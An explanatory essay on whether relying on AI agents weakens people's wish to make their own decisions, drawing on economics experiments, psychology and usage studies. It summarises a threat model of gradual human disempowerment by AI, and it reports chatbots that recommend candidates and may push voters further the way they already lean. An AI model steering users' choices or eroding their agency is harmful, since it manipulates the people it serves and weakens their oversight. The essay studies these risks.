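# Adaptive preferences and the declining wish for agency when AI runs people's affairs

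## What is it to stop wanting agency?

Agency in a human life means setting one's own ends, deciding how to pursue them, and having those decisions shape what happens. Nobody exercises it over everything. People hire accountants, let a spouse plan the holiday, and take the pills their doctor chose. All of these are delegation, which means letting another party decide or act on one's behalf, with or without the power to take the task back. By late 2026 large companies were offering AI systems that could take on many of a household's errands and choices at once. If the people who use them gradually stop wanting to decide things for themselves, and feel fine about it, it is surprisingly hard to say whether they have lost anything.

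Definitions of agency vary with their purpose. *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025) doesn't pick a canonical one, but lists seven capacities that a system can have to a greater or lesser degree. It can represent its surroundings and options, have goals, attach expected values to possible actions, choose among them, plan and monitor itself over time, learn when results differ from what it expected, and do all this more or less without outside control. By this measure, even a robot vacuum cleaner has some agency. People form and revise their end goals as well as their plans, whereas today's AI agents mostly receive their goals from the people operating them. In the everyday sense, agency also requires that a person's decisions have effects. A prisoner may have all seven capacities but still have little agency, because nothing the prisoner decides changes what happens next.

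### Handing over means and handing over ends

Most delegation concerns means rather than ends. Chai and Railton give the example of a driverless taxi: the passenger names the destination and the vehicle works out the rest, since a taxi whose rider had to specify every turn would be useless. Booking a flight, paying a bill and comparing insurance quotes are similar, because the person delegating still chooses the goal. Handing over ends, such as what to work at, whom to see or how to vote, is different because the person no longer chooses the goals.

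Many real cases fall near the line between handing over means and handing over ends. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) follows Adam Johnson, a graphic designer in West Virginia, who spent hours going through the midterm ballot with the chatbot. When Johnson raised the subject of guiding principles, it replied that it shouldn't tell anyone how to vote but could compare candidates on criteria the voter chose. Johnson then set out those criteria, including immigration. A vote is partly a means to the policies the voter wants, so this looks like delegated research as long as the principles were Johnson's own. But a researcher NPR interviewed warned that a chatbot may select material that pushes users further the way they already lean, leaving them more confident without having learned much. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can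 mislead voters* (McQue, 2026) reports that some chatbots have also been recommending candidates. A voter who follows such a recommendation without having settled what the vote is for has handed over something closer to an end.

There is also the matter of who keeps the last word. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) asked adults about 45 scenarios in nine areas of life and found that the wish to automate varied a great deal from one area to another. People who expected to save money wanted more automation, and people who worried about losing personal fulfilment wanted less. Participants also separated questions that a single scale from "I do it" to "the AI does it" would run together: how much of the task the AI should carry out, how closely they wanted to work with it, how far it should lead, and where human authority should remain. In their open-ended answers they leaned towards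 letting the AI do much of the work while they kept oversight, approval or the final decision. So someone can delegate nearly all the labour in a task and little of the authority. (The reverse happens too. A person who approves every request unread has kept the button and not much else.)

### What consumer agents do, and why some people worry

An AI agent, unlike a chatbot, acts as well as answers. Meta launched one called Muse in the United States in September 2026. It sends emails, books travel, fills out forms and negotiates for its user (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*), and Meta says it can also sell a car or lower a bill (Revell, 2026, *Meta introduces Muse, a personal AI agent that can send emails*). Two weeks after the launch, it topped Apple's App Store (CBS News, *Meta's Muse personal agent is a hit*). OpenAI's rival product,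 Dots, required a $100-a-month subscription until December 2, when the company extended it to the $20 plan (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*). A Dot keeps working after the user closes the app. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives examples: it detects that the internet bill has gone up and looks for a better deal, watches apartment listings, rearranges shifts at a volunteer event, and starts a refund request for an overpriced television once the user approves. US subscribers can approve a Dot's purchases through a wallet feature (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*). In nearly all of these cases the user delegates only the means, and often gives final approval. But Meta advertises a larger ambition in *Introducing Muse* (2026), which describes an agent that "suggests ideas" as well as helping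 people meet their goals. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has written that everyone's agent will work around the clock to "improve your relationships, health, career, finances, home management, hobbies, and more".

CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*, an October 2026 article on an argument AI researchers made the year before, opens with these same assistants. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) starts from the observation that economies, cultures and states serve human wants fairly well, and asks why. It attributes this partly to people steering these systems on purpose, by voting or choosing what to buy, but more to the systems having always needed human labour and thinking to function. A state that lives on its citizens' taxes, for example, has a reason to keep them educated and reasonably satisfied. If AI does the work better and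 more cheaply, that need disappears, and the deliberate steering weakens too. This can happen without any AI rebelling, because firms that insist on human oversight lose to firms that do not, and governments face similar pressure from rival governments. Losing influence in one system also makes it harder to keep in the others, since companies can use economic power to shape policy and public opinion. In the milder outcome, "relative disempowerment", people stay rich and may even grow richer while their say in what happens dwindles, and the prosperity hides the change. In the severe one, they can no longer secure basic necessities. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that the loss of influence could become effectively irreversible and amount to an existential catastrophe. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises the mechanisms in such scenarios, and groups the scenarios together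 as sharing an assumption that progress in AI will continue without interruption.

That argument does not require anyone to stop wanting influence, because competitive pressure would push out even people who badly want to go on deciding. Their wishes still affect the outcome, since people who miss what they have lost are more likely to demand it back. *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* (2026), a theoretical paper, raises the possibility of a population that has let AI replace much of its thinking and has no desire to reclaim it. Kulveit and colleagues note that culture shapes what people want, and that the modern Western regard for individual freedom would have seemed wrong or incomprehensible to many past societies. They hold that one can still ask how different cultures affect human welfare. That may be right, but then a future generation's lack of interest in deciding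 cannot be called a defect just because the present generation feels differently.

### Delegating more without wanting less

From the outside, a person who has stopped caring about making decisions looks the same as one who has found a very good assistant. A small example involving money shows the difference.

Maya has to choose a pension fund, and she likes making this choice herself enough to give up $20 of return to do so. Suppose she trusts the AI's figures and both options take equal effort. She then delegates only if the AI would earn her more than $20 extra. If it would earn her $5 extra, she chooses the fund herself. When a better model raises the gain to $50, she delegates, even though she still values deciding at $20. Her behaviour has changed because deciding for herself now means giving up $50 instead of $5. Her wish for agency would have declined only if the value she places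 on deciding had fallen, say to $2, in which case she would delegate even for a $5 gain.

| | AI would gain her $5 | AI would gain her $50 |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding is worth $20 to Maya | She decides | She delegates |
| Deciding is worth $2 to Maya | She delegates | She delegates |

In the right-hand column, where the AI is good enough, both versions of Maya behave identically, so watching her delegate shows an observer only that *v* is below $50. To find out whether it has fallen, someone would have to offer her the $5 choice again, or offer her a range of gains and record where she switches. Economists draw the same distinction for ordinary goods. If people drink less coffee because its price has doubled, they have moved along their demand curve, but if they have lost the taste for it, the curve itself has shifted. Demand for agency, likewise, is how much deciding people choose to keep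 for a given sacrifice in results, money or effort, and a count of how much they delegate leaves out that sacrifice. Muse's place at the top of the App Store is therefore poor evidence that anyone cares less about running their own affairs, since it may only show that running them by hand now means giving up more.

Effort has the same effect as lost return. If the pension provider's forms grow so long that Maya would pay $30 to avoid them, she will delegate for a $5 gain, even though her wish to choose is intact. Trust complicates matters more. If part of her $20 was really insurance against a bad AI, that part would shrink as her confidence grew, though she would care no less about choosing for its own sake. People do seem to place a premium of this general kind on choosing for themselves. *Choose Your Agent* (2026), on bargaining among several parties, offers suggestive evidence that users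 accept the extra mental work of using an AI adviser instead of an AI delegate to keep a sense of agency, even when this somewhat lowers their payoff. Years of delegating at $50 might also reduce the $20, but that is a causal claim, and a rising rate of delegation cannot establish it.

### Four contented delegators

Here, a "contented delegator" is someone who has handed most decisions to an AI, is satisfied, and does not want them back. People can reach that condition in very different ways, as in the following four imaginary cases.

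Ana first worked out which parts of her life she wanted to spend attention on, then gave an AI most of the rest. She has kept the skills to manage without it and a practical way to take things back. Her history is compatible with *v* never having fallen. She may have repeatedly faced a choice like Maya's with the $50 gain.

Ben never made any such decision. He let the AI handle his renewals, then his calendar, then his money, and each step was small. He can no longer manage alone, and he sees no loss in that. *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* calls this "preference inversion" when three conditions hold together: the person prefers to go on delegating, can no longer do the task unaided to the relevant standard, and discounts or denies the loss. The term doesn't apply to Ana, who has kept the ability, or to someone who has lost it and frankly says so. Ben may have had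 sensible reasons at every step. Kulveit and colleagues point out that when people expect AI to take over a task, they have less incentive to become good at it, which makes the takeover more likely.

Cleo grew up in a household that an AI ran. It arranged her schooling, her meals and most of her friendships, and she has never decided much. It is odd to speak of a decline in her case, since she never started at $20 and fell to $2. If the wish to decide has weakened, it did so between her grandparents' generation and hers, and it may have done so without any one person feeling the change.

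Dev wanted to keep making his own decisions, so he did his own banking and wrote his own job applications until the banks and employers would deal only with AI agents. Kulveit and colleagues foresee something similar in cultural life, where people might need an AI to take part in some areas, much as they now need lawyers to deal with the legal system. Dev gave in and got an agent, and now he says he never liked all that paperwork and choosing anyway. Philosophers would suspect an adaptive preference, one that a person holds because of which options were, or seemed, available, but it may also be true that he never liked it.

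All four would give the same answer to a survey asking whether they were happy with the arrangement.

### The puzzle

Treating that answer as settling the matter seems to give contentment too much weight. It would mean that no loss of agency counts once people have stopped minding it. Perhaps the banks wronged Dev while he still resented them, but his loss would have ended the day he came round. Anyone who wanted to take decisions away from people could likewise repair the damage by getting them to like it, and an AI that talks to its users all day would be well placed to help.

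If instead the answer does not settle it, someone has to explain why Ben's verdict on his own life is not final, and on what authority they overrule it. This is why welfare economists usually go by people's own preferences and choices. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) grants that deferring to preferences protects pluralism, the freedom of people to hold different ideas of a good life, but considers this protection fragile when AI systems help to shape the preferences they serve. The paper warns that an AI delegate may pursue a person's stated goal while steadily narrowing that person's capacity to revise it. It would therefore look beyond satisfaction to whether people have meaningful options, understand the consequences, can refuse or leave, can still change their ends, and have some part in governing the systems that structure their choices. Ana does well on most of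 these counts. Dev cannot leave, and Ben could leave only in the sense that nobody would stop him.

Ben can reply that he never asked for exits or revisable ends, and that anyone who lists what he ought to want is also deciding on his behalf. Cleo could say the same, though she has never known what it is like to want those things. Anyone who overrules Ben needs a reason that does not also apply to Ana, who is just as content and delegates just as much.

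## Do people value deciding for themselves, apart from the results?

What people generally want may give us such a reason. Ben's indifference calls for an explanation if nearly everyone cares about deciding for its own sake, but it is ordinary if hardly anyone does. Psychologists have studied the question mostly by asking people about themselves, and economists mostly by testing whether people will pay to make their own decisions.

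The standard questionnaire is the Desirability of Control scale, which the psychologists Jerry Burger and Harris Cooper published in 1979. Respondents rate how much they agree with each of twenty statements, from 1 to 7. Some statements are about making one's own decisions, and others are about leading, planning ahead or avoiding situations where someone else is in charge. When Burger and Cooper gave people the scale a second time, the two sets of scores correlated at 0.75, which suggests a fairly lasting trait. Burger (1987) notes that theorists had widely assumed that people prefer to control the events in their lives, other things being equal, but that individuals differ a good deal in how much control they want. People at the low end dislike responsibility even for their own lives and would rather have others decide.

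However, people can agree with a statement without giving anything up, and their agreement leaves their motive unclear. Someone who insists on choosing their own pension fund may enjoy choosing, or may think they would choose better than anyone else.

### Putting a price on a decision

Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, devised a laboratory game to separate these motives. It pairs a principal, who starts out with the right to decide, with an agent. Whoever holds this right in the end picks one of two projects, one better for the principal and the other better for the agent, and chooses how much costly effort to put in. More effort makes the project more likely to succeed. The principal sets the minimum effort she would require from the agent to let him decide. The agent then chooses an effort without knowing this minimum. If his effort meets it, he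 decides; otherwise the principal's own choices take effect. She does best to state her true minimum, because setting it too high would make her reject offers she would rather accept.

Suppose Maya is the principal. If she keeps the decision right, she has some chance of a payoff, less the cost of her effort. If she delegates at exactly her minimum, she has a different chance of a different payoff. By naming that minimum, she has treated the two gambles as equally good. In a later part of the experiment, she sees the same gambles as plain lotteries, with nothing to decide, and the experimenters find out what sure sum she would accept in place of each. If she cares only about results, the two sums should match. Suppose instead that she values the gamble from keeping control at 120 points and the gamble from delegating at 140. This means she required an extra 20 points to give up the decision.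 Her attitude to risk can't explain the gap, since it affects both valuations. Bartling and colleagues found that the large majority of their participants valued the decision right beyond its usefulness. The average gap was about 17%, as in this invented example.

*The Control Premium* (Owens, Grossman and Fackler, 2014) reports a similar result in a setting where nobody's interests conflicted. Each participant and an anonymous partner were going to take ten-question quizzes with different questions. Participants looked at each question for fifteen seconds, then estimated the chance that they, or the partner, would answer it correctly. A payment rule rewarded honest estimates. Participants learned only afterwards that they would choose between pairs of bets. One bet paid $20 if they answered a particular question correctly, and the other paid $20 if the partner answered a different one correctly.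 The screen displayed their own estimates. A participant who had put her own chance at 50% and her partner's at 55% would therefore expect to win $1 less by betting on herself.

Based on these estimates, people who cared only about money would have bet on themselves in 56.4% of the choices, but participants did so in 64.9%. The first figure is above 50% because people were overconfident, which is why the estimates had to come first. The average participant was willing to give up 8% to 15% of expected earnings to bet on themselves.

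People varied a lot around that average. The 2012 working paper by Owens and colleagues, whose choice rates differ somewhat from the published ones, reports the results by person. On a strict count, 45 of the 69 people whose choices followed a consistent rule showed no premium, 18 paid to keep control, and 6 paid to give it up. The premium also shrank as it cost more. When the two estimates were within ten points of each other, participants bet on themselves 12 percentage points more often than they would have if they cared only about money. When the estimates were more than twenty points apart, almost everyone took the better odds.

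If people value deciding for themselves at 10 or 15% of the stakes, that preference can determine who does a job when a person and an AI are about equally good at it. When the AI is far better, the preference has little effect, as it did for Maya once delegating gained her $50.

It isn't clear what participants in the quiz experiment were paying for. Betting on themselves gave them no extra decisions, so "self-reliance" may describe the preference better than "control". They might also have been reluctant to bet on a stranger whose abilities they didn't know. In the working paper, some participants were given more information, including the partner's score on an earlier quiz and the share of people who had previously answered the question correctly. The average individual premium did not fall, but the effect across all choices nearly vanished, which the paper attributes largely to a few people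 who repeatedly bet on their partners. *Don't patronize me! An experiment on preferences for authorship* suggests another explanation, that people want to have contributed to the outcome. It cites work by Dietvorst and colleagues, whose participants refused to use algorithms that predicted far better than they could unless they could have a small effect on the prediction. It also cites evidence that people simply dislike having others affect what they earn.

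How much people will pay for something also doesn't settle whether it is worth having. Some people pay extra for a lucky number on a licence plate. According to the working paper, money lost through overconfidence is easy to count as a loss of welfare, but it is not clear that money spent on keeping control should count the same way, since the person may have got something for it. Likewise, if Ben refused to pay anything to decide for himself, that would not prove he had lost nothing.

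### Preferring not to decide

Other research finds people avoiding decisions. The best-known work is on choice overload, the idea that too many options put people off choosing. For *When Choice Is Demotivating*, Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper (2000) set up a tasting table in a Californian grocery shop with either 6 or 24 jams. The larger display attracted more shoppers, but only 3% of those who stopped there bought a jar, against 30% at the smaller one. Later experiments often failed to replicate this result. In *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?*, Benjamin Scheibehenne and colleagues (2010) pooled 50 experiments and found an average effect close to zero, with large differences between studies. In *Choice Overload*, Alexander Chernev and colleagues (2015) found that overload was more likely under some conditions, such as when the options were hard to compare or people did not know what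 they liked.

Even where choice overload is real, it comes from having too many options. A shopper overwhelmed by 24 jams may want fewer to choose from but still want to pick one personally. An AI assistant could provide a shortlist without placing the order.

Patients come closer to wanting someone else to decide. *Not All Patients Want to Participate in Decision Making* (Levinson et al., 2005) found that 96% of 2,765 US adults surveyed wanted doctors to offer them choices and ask their opinion, but 52% preferred to leave the final decision to the doctor. Serious illness may strengthen that preference. *Decision Making During Serious Illness* (Degner and Sloan, 1992) found that 59% of newly diagnosed cancer patients wanted their doctors to choose the treatment, whereas 64% of members of the public expected to want to choose it themselves if they got cancer. The two groups were different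 people, so the comparison is rough, but it gives some reason to doubt healthy people's predictions about what they would want if they were ill.

However, doctors know more than patients, and the surveys, unlike the economists' studies, did not hold the expected result constant. A patient who values choosing may still let the doctor decide because a mistake could be fatal.

How people respond to losing a choice also depends on who makes it for them. In *Rethinking the Value of Choice* (1999), Iyengar and Lepper gave word puzzles to children aged seven to nine in San Francisco. Some children picked the type of puzzle themselves, while others were told that an experimenter or their mother had picked it. European American children did best when they had chosen. Asian American children did best when they believed their mothers had chosen. Both groups did worse when the experimenter, a stranger,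 had chosen. For the Asian American children, leaving the choice to someone they trusted evidently did not reduce their motivation.

### Handing decisions to an AI

Researchers often explain people's reluctance to use algorithms as "algorithm aversion", a distrust of machine judgement that grows after people see it err. Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf (2025), in *Delegating in the Age of AI*, asked whether a more general dislike of giving up decisions could explain it. In two laboratory experiments with real payments, one on hiring and one on forecasting, the same participants stated their willingness to delegate to an AI and, separately, to a human. Participants delegated too little to both, even when they knew that both performed better than they did, but they were more willing to delegate to the AI. If distrust of machines were the main obstacle, one would expect them to prefer the human.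 Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf conclude that a general preference for decision autonomy may matter more than distrust of AI. Overconfidence may also contribute, because a participant can accept that an agent does better on average and still expect to beat it this time.

Across two experiments with 5,639 participants, Hüholt and Szech (2026) also found, in *Trusting machines with morality*, that more people wanted to delegate moral decisions to an AI than to another person. Earlier research had suggested that people are sceptical of AI making such decisions. One possible explanation is that people dislike delegating partly because it means giving way to another person. Bartling's principals had to give way to an agent with its own interests, and the quiz-takers had to depend on a stranger. If an AI does not feel like a person, people may be more willing to delegate to it than the experiments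 between humans would suggest.

People's willingness to use an AI also depends on how it takes part. In the bargaining experiment in *Choose Your Agent*, 243 participants traded coloured chips in groups of three over three games. Each game offered a different kind of AI: an adviser that recommended moves, a coach that commented on moves participants had drafted, or a delegate that could act for them with no veto. Participants could ignore the AI on any turn. When asked which version they would use again, 44% picked the adviser, 19% the delegate and 15% the coach, while 21% wanted none. Groups with access to the delegate earned more than groups in an earlier study without AI, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. It is therefore uncertain how much, if anything, people lose in earnings by keeping control in this game.

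It is also unclear why participants chose the adviser. They were deliberately not told that the AI played better than people do, so they may have been sensibly cautious about an unproven machine. About 71% of those who asked the adviser for a trade offer submitted it unchanged, which suggests that many people valued being able to overrule the AI more than actually doing so. The participants who wanted no AI had reported the lowest confidence of any group before play began, so high self-confidence does not seem to explain their choice.

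Some experiments find little reluctance to delegate. *Trust in interactions with AI systems*, from the Swiss economics institute TWI, summarises one in which people chose between lotteries. Most were happy from the start to delegate to an algorithm that maximised expected winnings. Clearly fewer delegated to an algorithm designed to predict, from their earlier choices, what they would have chosen themselves, and dissatisfaction with its choices was not the main reason. Perhaps people were more willing to use the first algorithm because its goal was plain and fixed, whereas the second relied on a guess about what they wanted. RC Trust's *When cooperation is handed to an algorithm*, on research with games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, describes participants who delegated again when delegation had earned them more and returned to playing for themselves when it had not. That looks like indifference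 to control, but people who valued control modestly would behave in much the same way if the difference in earnings mattered more to them.

Laboratory games cover only a small part of life. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* surveyed 289 US adults from April to July 2026, asking each person about one task from each of nine areas of life. Participants rated how much of each task they would want an AI to do if it could do all of it, from 0 (none) to 4 (the whole task).

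| Area of life | Mean preference for automation (0–4) |
|---|---|
| Travel | 2.40 |
| Communication | 2.37 |
| Learning and skills | 2.26 |
| Household | 2.09 |
| Personal finance | 2.07 |
| Work | 1.96 |
| Physical health | 1.95 |
| Creative work | 1.93 |
| Mental health and emotional support | 1.51 |

People wanted to delegate the whole task in only 15% of answers, and none of it in 16%. Averages can hide these differences, as in personal finance, where 17% wanted to hand over everything and almost 19% nothing.

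Respondents also rated how much they worried that automating the task would make their life less exciting or fulfilling. With other factors held constant, each extra point of worry went with a preference for automation about 0.08 points lower, while each extra point of trust in the AI went with one about 0.47 points higher. The worry about fulfilment is the survey's closest measure of valuing an activity for itself, and its association with people's preferences was real but small. People also asked for the final say less often than their liking for collaboration might suggest. Among the written answers from people open to some automation, 48% asked the AI to carry out the task and only about 9% explicitly asked to keep review, approval or the last word.

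It is hard to generalize from these figures because everyone in the sample had used AI before, and 62% felt positive about it. The tasks were also hypothetical, and respondents gave up nothing by keeping a task for themselves. A low score for mental health may mean that people want to handle their own troubles, or that they expect AI to handle them badly.

### Needing autonomy without wanting it

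People may need things they don't want, according to self-determination theory, which the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan developed. The theory holds that everyone has three basic psychological needs: autonomy, competence (feeling effective) and relatedness (feeling connected to others). Vansteenkiste, Ryan and Soenens (2020) say the evidence for these needs extends across life stages, cultures and personalities. The theory treats the needs as innate rather than as learned preferences. *Studying Motivation in ADHD* explains that, on this view, people benefit from having the needs met even if neither they nor their culture consciously value them. If this is right, Ben could be going without something he needs but has no wish for, much as a person with no appetite can be malnourished.

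Because the theory treats the needs as universal, its early versions did not consider how strongly different people want them, as *Does need strength influence the impact of supervision styles* points out. Chen, Vansteenkiste and colleagues (2014), in *Basic psychological need satisfaction, need frustration, and need strength across four cultures*, put that gap to the test. They asked 1,051 young people in Belgium, China, Peru and the United States how far each need was satisfied, how much they desired it, and how well they were doing. In outline, the test fits an equation of this form:

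well-being = *a* + *b* × satisfaction + *c* × desire + *d* × (satisfaction × desire)

If autonomy helped only those who wanted it, *d* would be positive, because satisfying the need would help people more when they strongly desired it. The theory predicts that *b* is positive and *d* is about zero. Chen and colleagues found this pattern for all three needs, with equivalent results in the four countries.

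This evidence is suggestive, but it does not show that Ben is missing anything. The questionnaires measured everything at the same time, so feeling well may lead people to report more autonomy. And a *d* near zero among young people, most of whom presumably want some autonomy, is weak evidence about someone who has almost stopped wanting it.

The larger difficulty is that "autonomy", as this theory defines it, does not require making many decisions. *Cross-level pathways from teacher autonomy support to adolescent intrinsic motivation* uses the theory's usual definition, which is the experience of volition and of endorsing one's own actions. Questionnaires measure it by asking, for example, whether people's decisions reflect what they really want, and whether most of what they do feels like something they have to do. A person can therefore have autonomy while willingly following someone else's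 choice, which would explain the children who did best with puzzles they thought their mothers had picked. Valery Chirkov and colleagues (2003) defend the same distinction in *Differentiating Autonomy From Individualism and Independence*. They found that people in South Korea, Russia, Turkey and the United States who endorsed the cultural practices they followed reported greater well-being, whether those practices were individualist or collectivist.

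On that definition, the theory does not clearly count against Ben's arrangement. If he is glad of it, he may score as high on autonomy as Ana does. His lost skills might lower his competence score, but those questions are about feeling capable, and he may feel capable with the AI at hand. Dev would have scored badly in the month the banks stopped dealing with him, and might score well now. Cleo may endorse every part of her day without ever having had another kind of day to compare it with, and none of these questionnaires includes a question about that.

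## Does relying on AI weaken the wish to decide?

Most of the surveys and experiments described so far record what people wanted at a single moment. Ben's history raises the question of whether years of letting an AI decide make people care less about deciding. Warnings about this often conflate four claims: that people delegate more, lose skill, lose confidence in their own judgement, and stop wanting to decide. Any of these changes can happen without the others. Maya might hand over her pension because the AI now earns her an extra $50, forget how to compare funds, and doubt that she could learn again, yet still be willing to give up $20 to choose for herself.

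### Delegating more

People use AI for more of their lives than they did a few years ago. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* cites usage data in which more than 70% of ChatGPT conversations concern matters outside work. Its own survey found that people who had already used AI for a task wanted it to do more of that task. Using AI may create a taste for it, but people who like delegating presumably also try AI sooner, and a survey that questions each person once can't distinguish between these explanations. The same paper cites a 2025 Pew Research Center survey in which a majority of US adults wanted more control over how AI is used in their lives, so growing use does not show that people have stopped wanting a say.

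### Losing skill

The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from medicine. During a colonoscopy, doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and an AI tool can mark suspicious spots on their screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined how doctors who regularly used such a tool performed without it. Four Polish centres had introduced one in late 2021, as part of a trial that switched it on or off depending on the date. The study compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the tool arrived with 648 unassisted ones from the three months after. The 19 doctors had each already performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

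The total number of procedures at the centres also rose over the same period, from 795 to 1,382. Poland had suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients off their waiting lists. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by the Science Media Centre (2025), suggested that the heavier workload might explain the result. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, notes that the study has no figures for how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which affects how much they find, and that the two groups of patients probably differed in ways the statistics did not correct for. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who rely on AI become less motivated and less focused without it. If so, their finding would be closer to a change in what doctors want, but they did not measure motivation.

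*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence of lost skill. A more recent study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no decline. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, before they had an AI tool, while they used it, and after they stopped. It measured how often the doctors found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across, which is less precise than counting adenomas because it relies on the doctor's estimate of size.

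| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues: 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Pedersen and colleagues: 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Pedersen and colleagues: 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The inexperienced doctors seem to have kept some of their improvement, but this gain disappears once the analysis accounts for which doctors did the procedures. Pedersen and colleagues point out that their doctors had stopped using AI altogether, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. The Polish decline may therefore have been temporary. Still, the Norwegian study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so ordinary improvement with practice could have hidden a loss. Its margin of error for the experienced doctors is also consistent with a fall of roughly five percentage points.

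*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025), the essay-writing study that popularised the phrase "cognitive debt", is weaker evidence. In the study, 54 people wrote essays in three sessions while electrodes recorded their brain activity. Eighteen used ChatGPT, 18 used a search engine and 18 used no tools. Eighteen participants returned for a fourth session, in which those who had used ChatGPT wrote unaided and those who had written unaided used ChatGPT. In the first three sessions, the ChatGPT group showed the weakest connectivity between brain regions, felt little ownership of their essays and had trouble quoting from them minutes after finishing. When ChatGPT users later wrote unaided, their connectivity was still comparatively weak. The project page calls the conclusions preliminary and lists the small sample, drawn from a few neighbouring universities, among the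 limitations.

Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, estimate that a study of this design needs about 159 participants. They also object that Kosmyna and colleagues ran up to 1,000 statistical tests on the brain data without explaining clearly how they corrected for so many, and that the paper's results and discussion sections contradict each other about who quoted better in the fourth session. Kosmyna and colleagues took participants' answers to interview questions about authorship as signs of a diminished sense of "cognitive agency". Stanković, Hirche and colleagues object that people who let a chatbot write much of an essay may feel that it isn't theirs simply because they didn't write much of it.

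Experiments that take the AI away and measure what people do next are more informative. In one experiment from *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 168 people worked on reading-comprehension problems, about half of them with an AI's help. Nobody had help on the last three problems. The people who had been using AI solved 76% of these, against 89% in the control group, and they skipped problems more often. Earlier experiments with mathematical problems had similar results. The paper interprets the skipping as a loss of persistence and motivation. That may be right, but people who have just lost a convenient tool may also be annoyed, or may find the remaining work tedious by comparison. The effect could also be brief, since the experiment measured people just after they lost the AI.

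Longer-term evidence is mostly observational. *PAUSE* (2026), which presents a tool for reflecting on one's AI use, cites an analysis of 3.2 million interactions with tutoring software over ten years. After ChatGPT's release, students spent much less time on the kinds of problems AI could do for them and remembered less in later supervised tests. *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* cites Dahmani and Bohbot (2020), who found that people who had relied more on GPS had poorer spatial memory when navigating without it. A follow-up three years later also showed this. People with a poor sense of direction probably use GPS more, but that alone would not explain a change over time.

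Some skills probably fade when people stop using them, but it is much less certain how fast this happens with AI or how long the loss lasts.

### Losing confidence

People can lose skill without losing confidence. *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* draws on a 2015 study by Fisher, Goddu and Keil, which found that searching the internet inflates people's estimates of what they themselves know. Someone who relies on an AI could likewise get worse at a task while thinking they have improved, which would fit the case of Ben, who sees no loss.

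Low confidence doesn't reliably lead people to hand decisions to AI, either. In the chip-trading experiment, the participants who wanted no AI had started out the least confident. How people rate themselves relative to the AI may matter more, and that rating can fall merely because the AI has improved.

### What people hand over to Claude

The largest study of real use, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), comes mainly from Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude. It analysed 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. A small AI model filtered out clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model then rated the rest, from "none" to "severe", for three risks: that the conversation would distort the user's picture of reality, that the user would let the AI make moral judgements for them, and that the user would hand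 over actions that ought to express their own values. The larger model's ratings were within one level of human raters' more than 95% of the time, though that is a fairly lenient test on a four-level scale.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorting reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, about one in 1,300. Moderate cases were more common, especially in personal matters. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried at least one moderate or severe risk, compared with under 1% in software development. Some users repeatedly asked what to say to a romantic interest and apparently sent the AI's words unchanged. A few of the most dependent users asked whether to shower or eat first.

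These ratings describe a risk, and the researchers looked separately for signs of actual harm. In 0.018% of conversations, users seemed to have acted against their own values with the AI's help, for example by sending a message it had drafted and then writing "it wasn't me". That is probably an undercount, because people who regret such a message may never tell the chatbot.

Sharma and colleagues also examined a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk got a higher share of thumbs up than average. Ratings were well below average when users had evidently acted against their values, but above average when users had come to believe something false, which suggests that they hadn't noticed it was false. The share of risky conversations in this set rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but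 Sharma and colleagues can't say why. Users may have grown more comfortable confiding in Claude. Or, as Claude made fewer simple mistakes, users may have submitted fewer ratings about them, leaving personal conversations as a larger share of the set.

Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the high ratings could reflect "a robust human desire to defer". If so, AI may not have produced the desire. The researchers looked at each conversation separately, so they cannot tell whether someone who asked for one script in January was asking for ten by June. Their scale might also have missed Ben for years. It rates help with low-stakes or technical tasks as no risk, and his renewals and calendar, judged separately, would probably have received that rating. Together, though, they start to resemble the scale's top level, in which a user hands over many decisions across different parts of life.

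### How use could weaken the wish

Researchers have proposed several ways that using AI could make people care less about making their own decisions. The simplest is habit. A person whose AI has renewed their insurance five years in a row may no longer notice that there is a decision to make.

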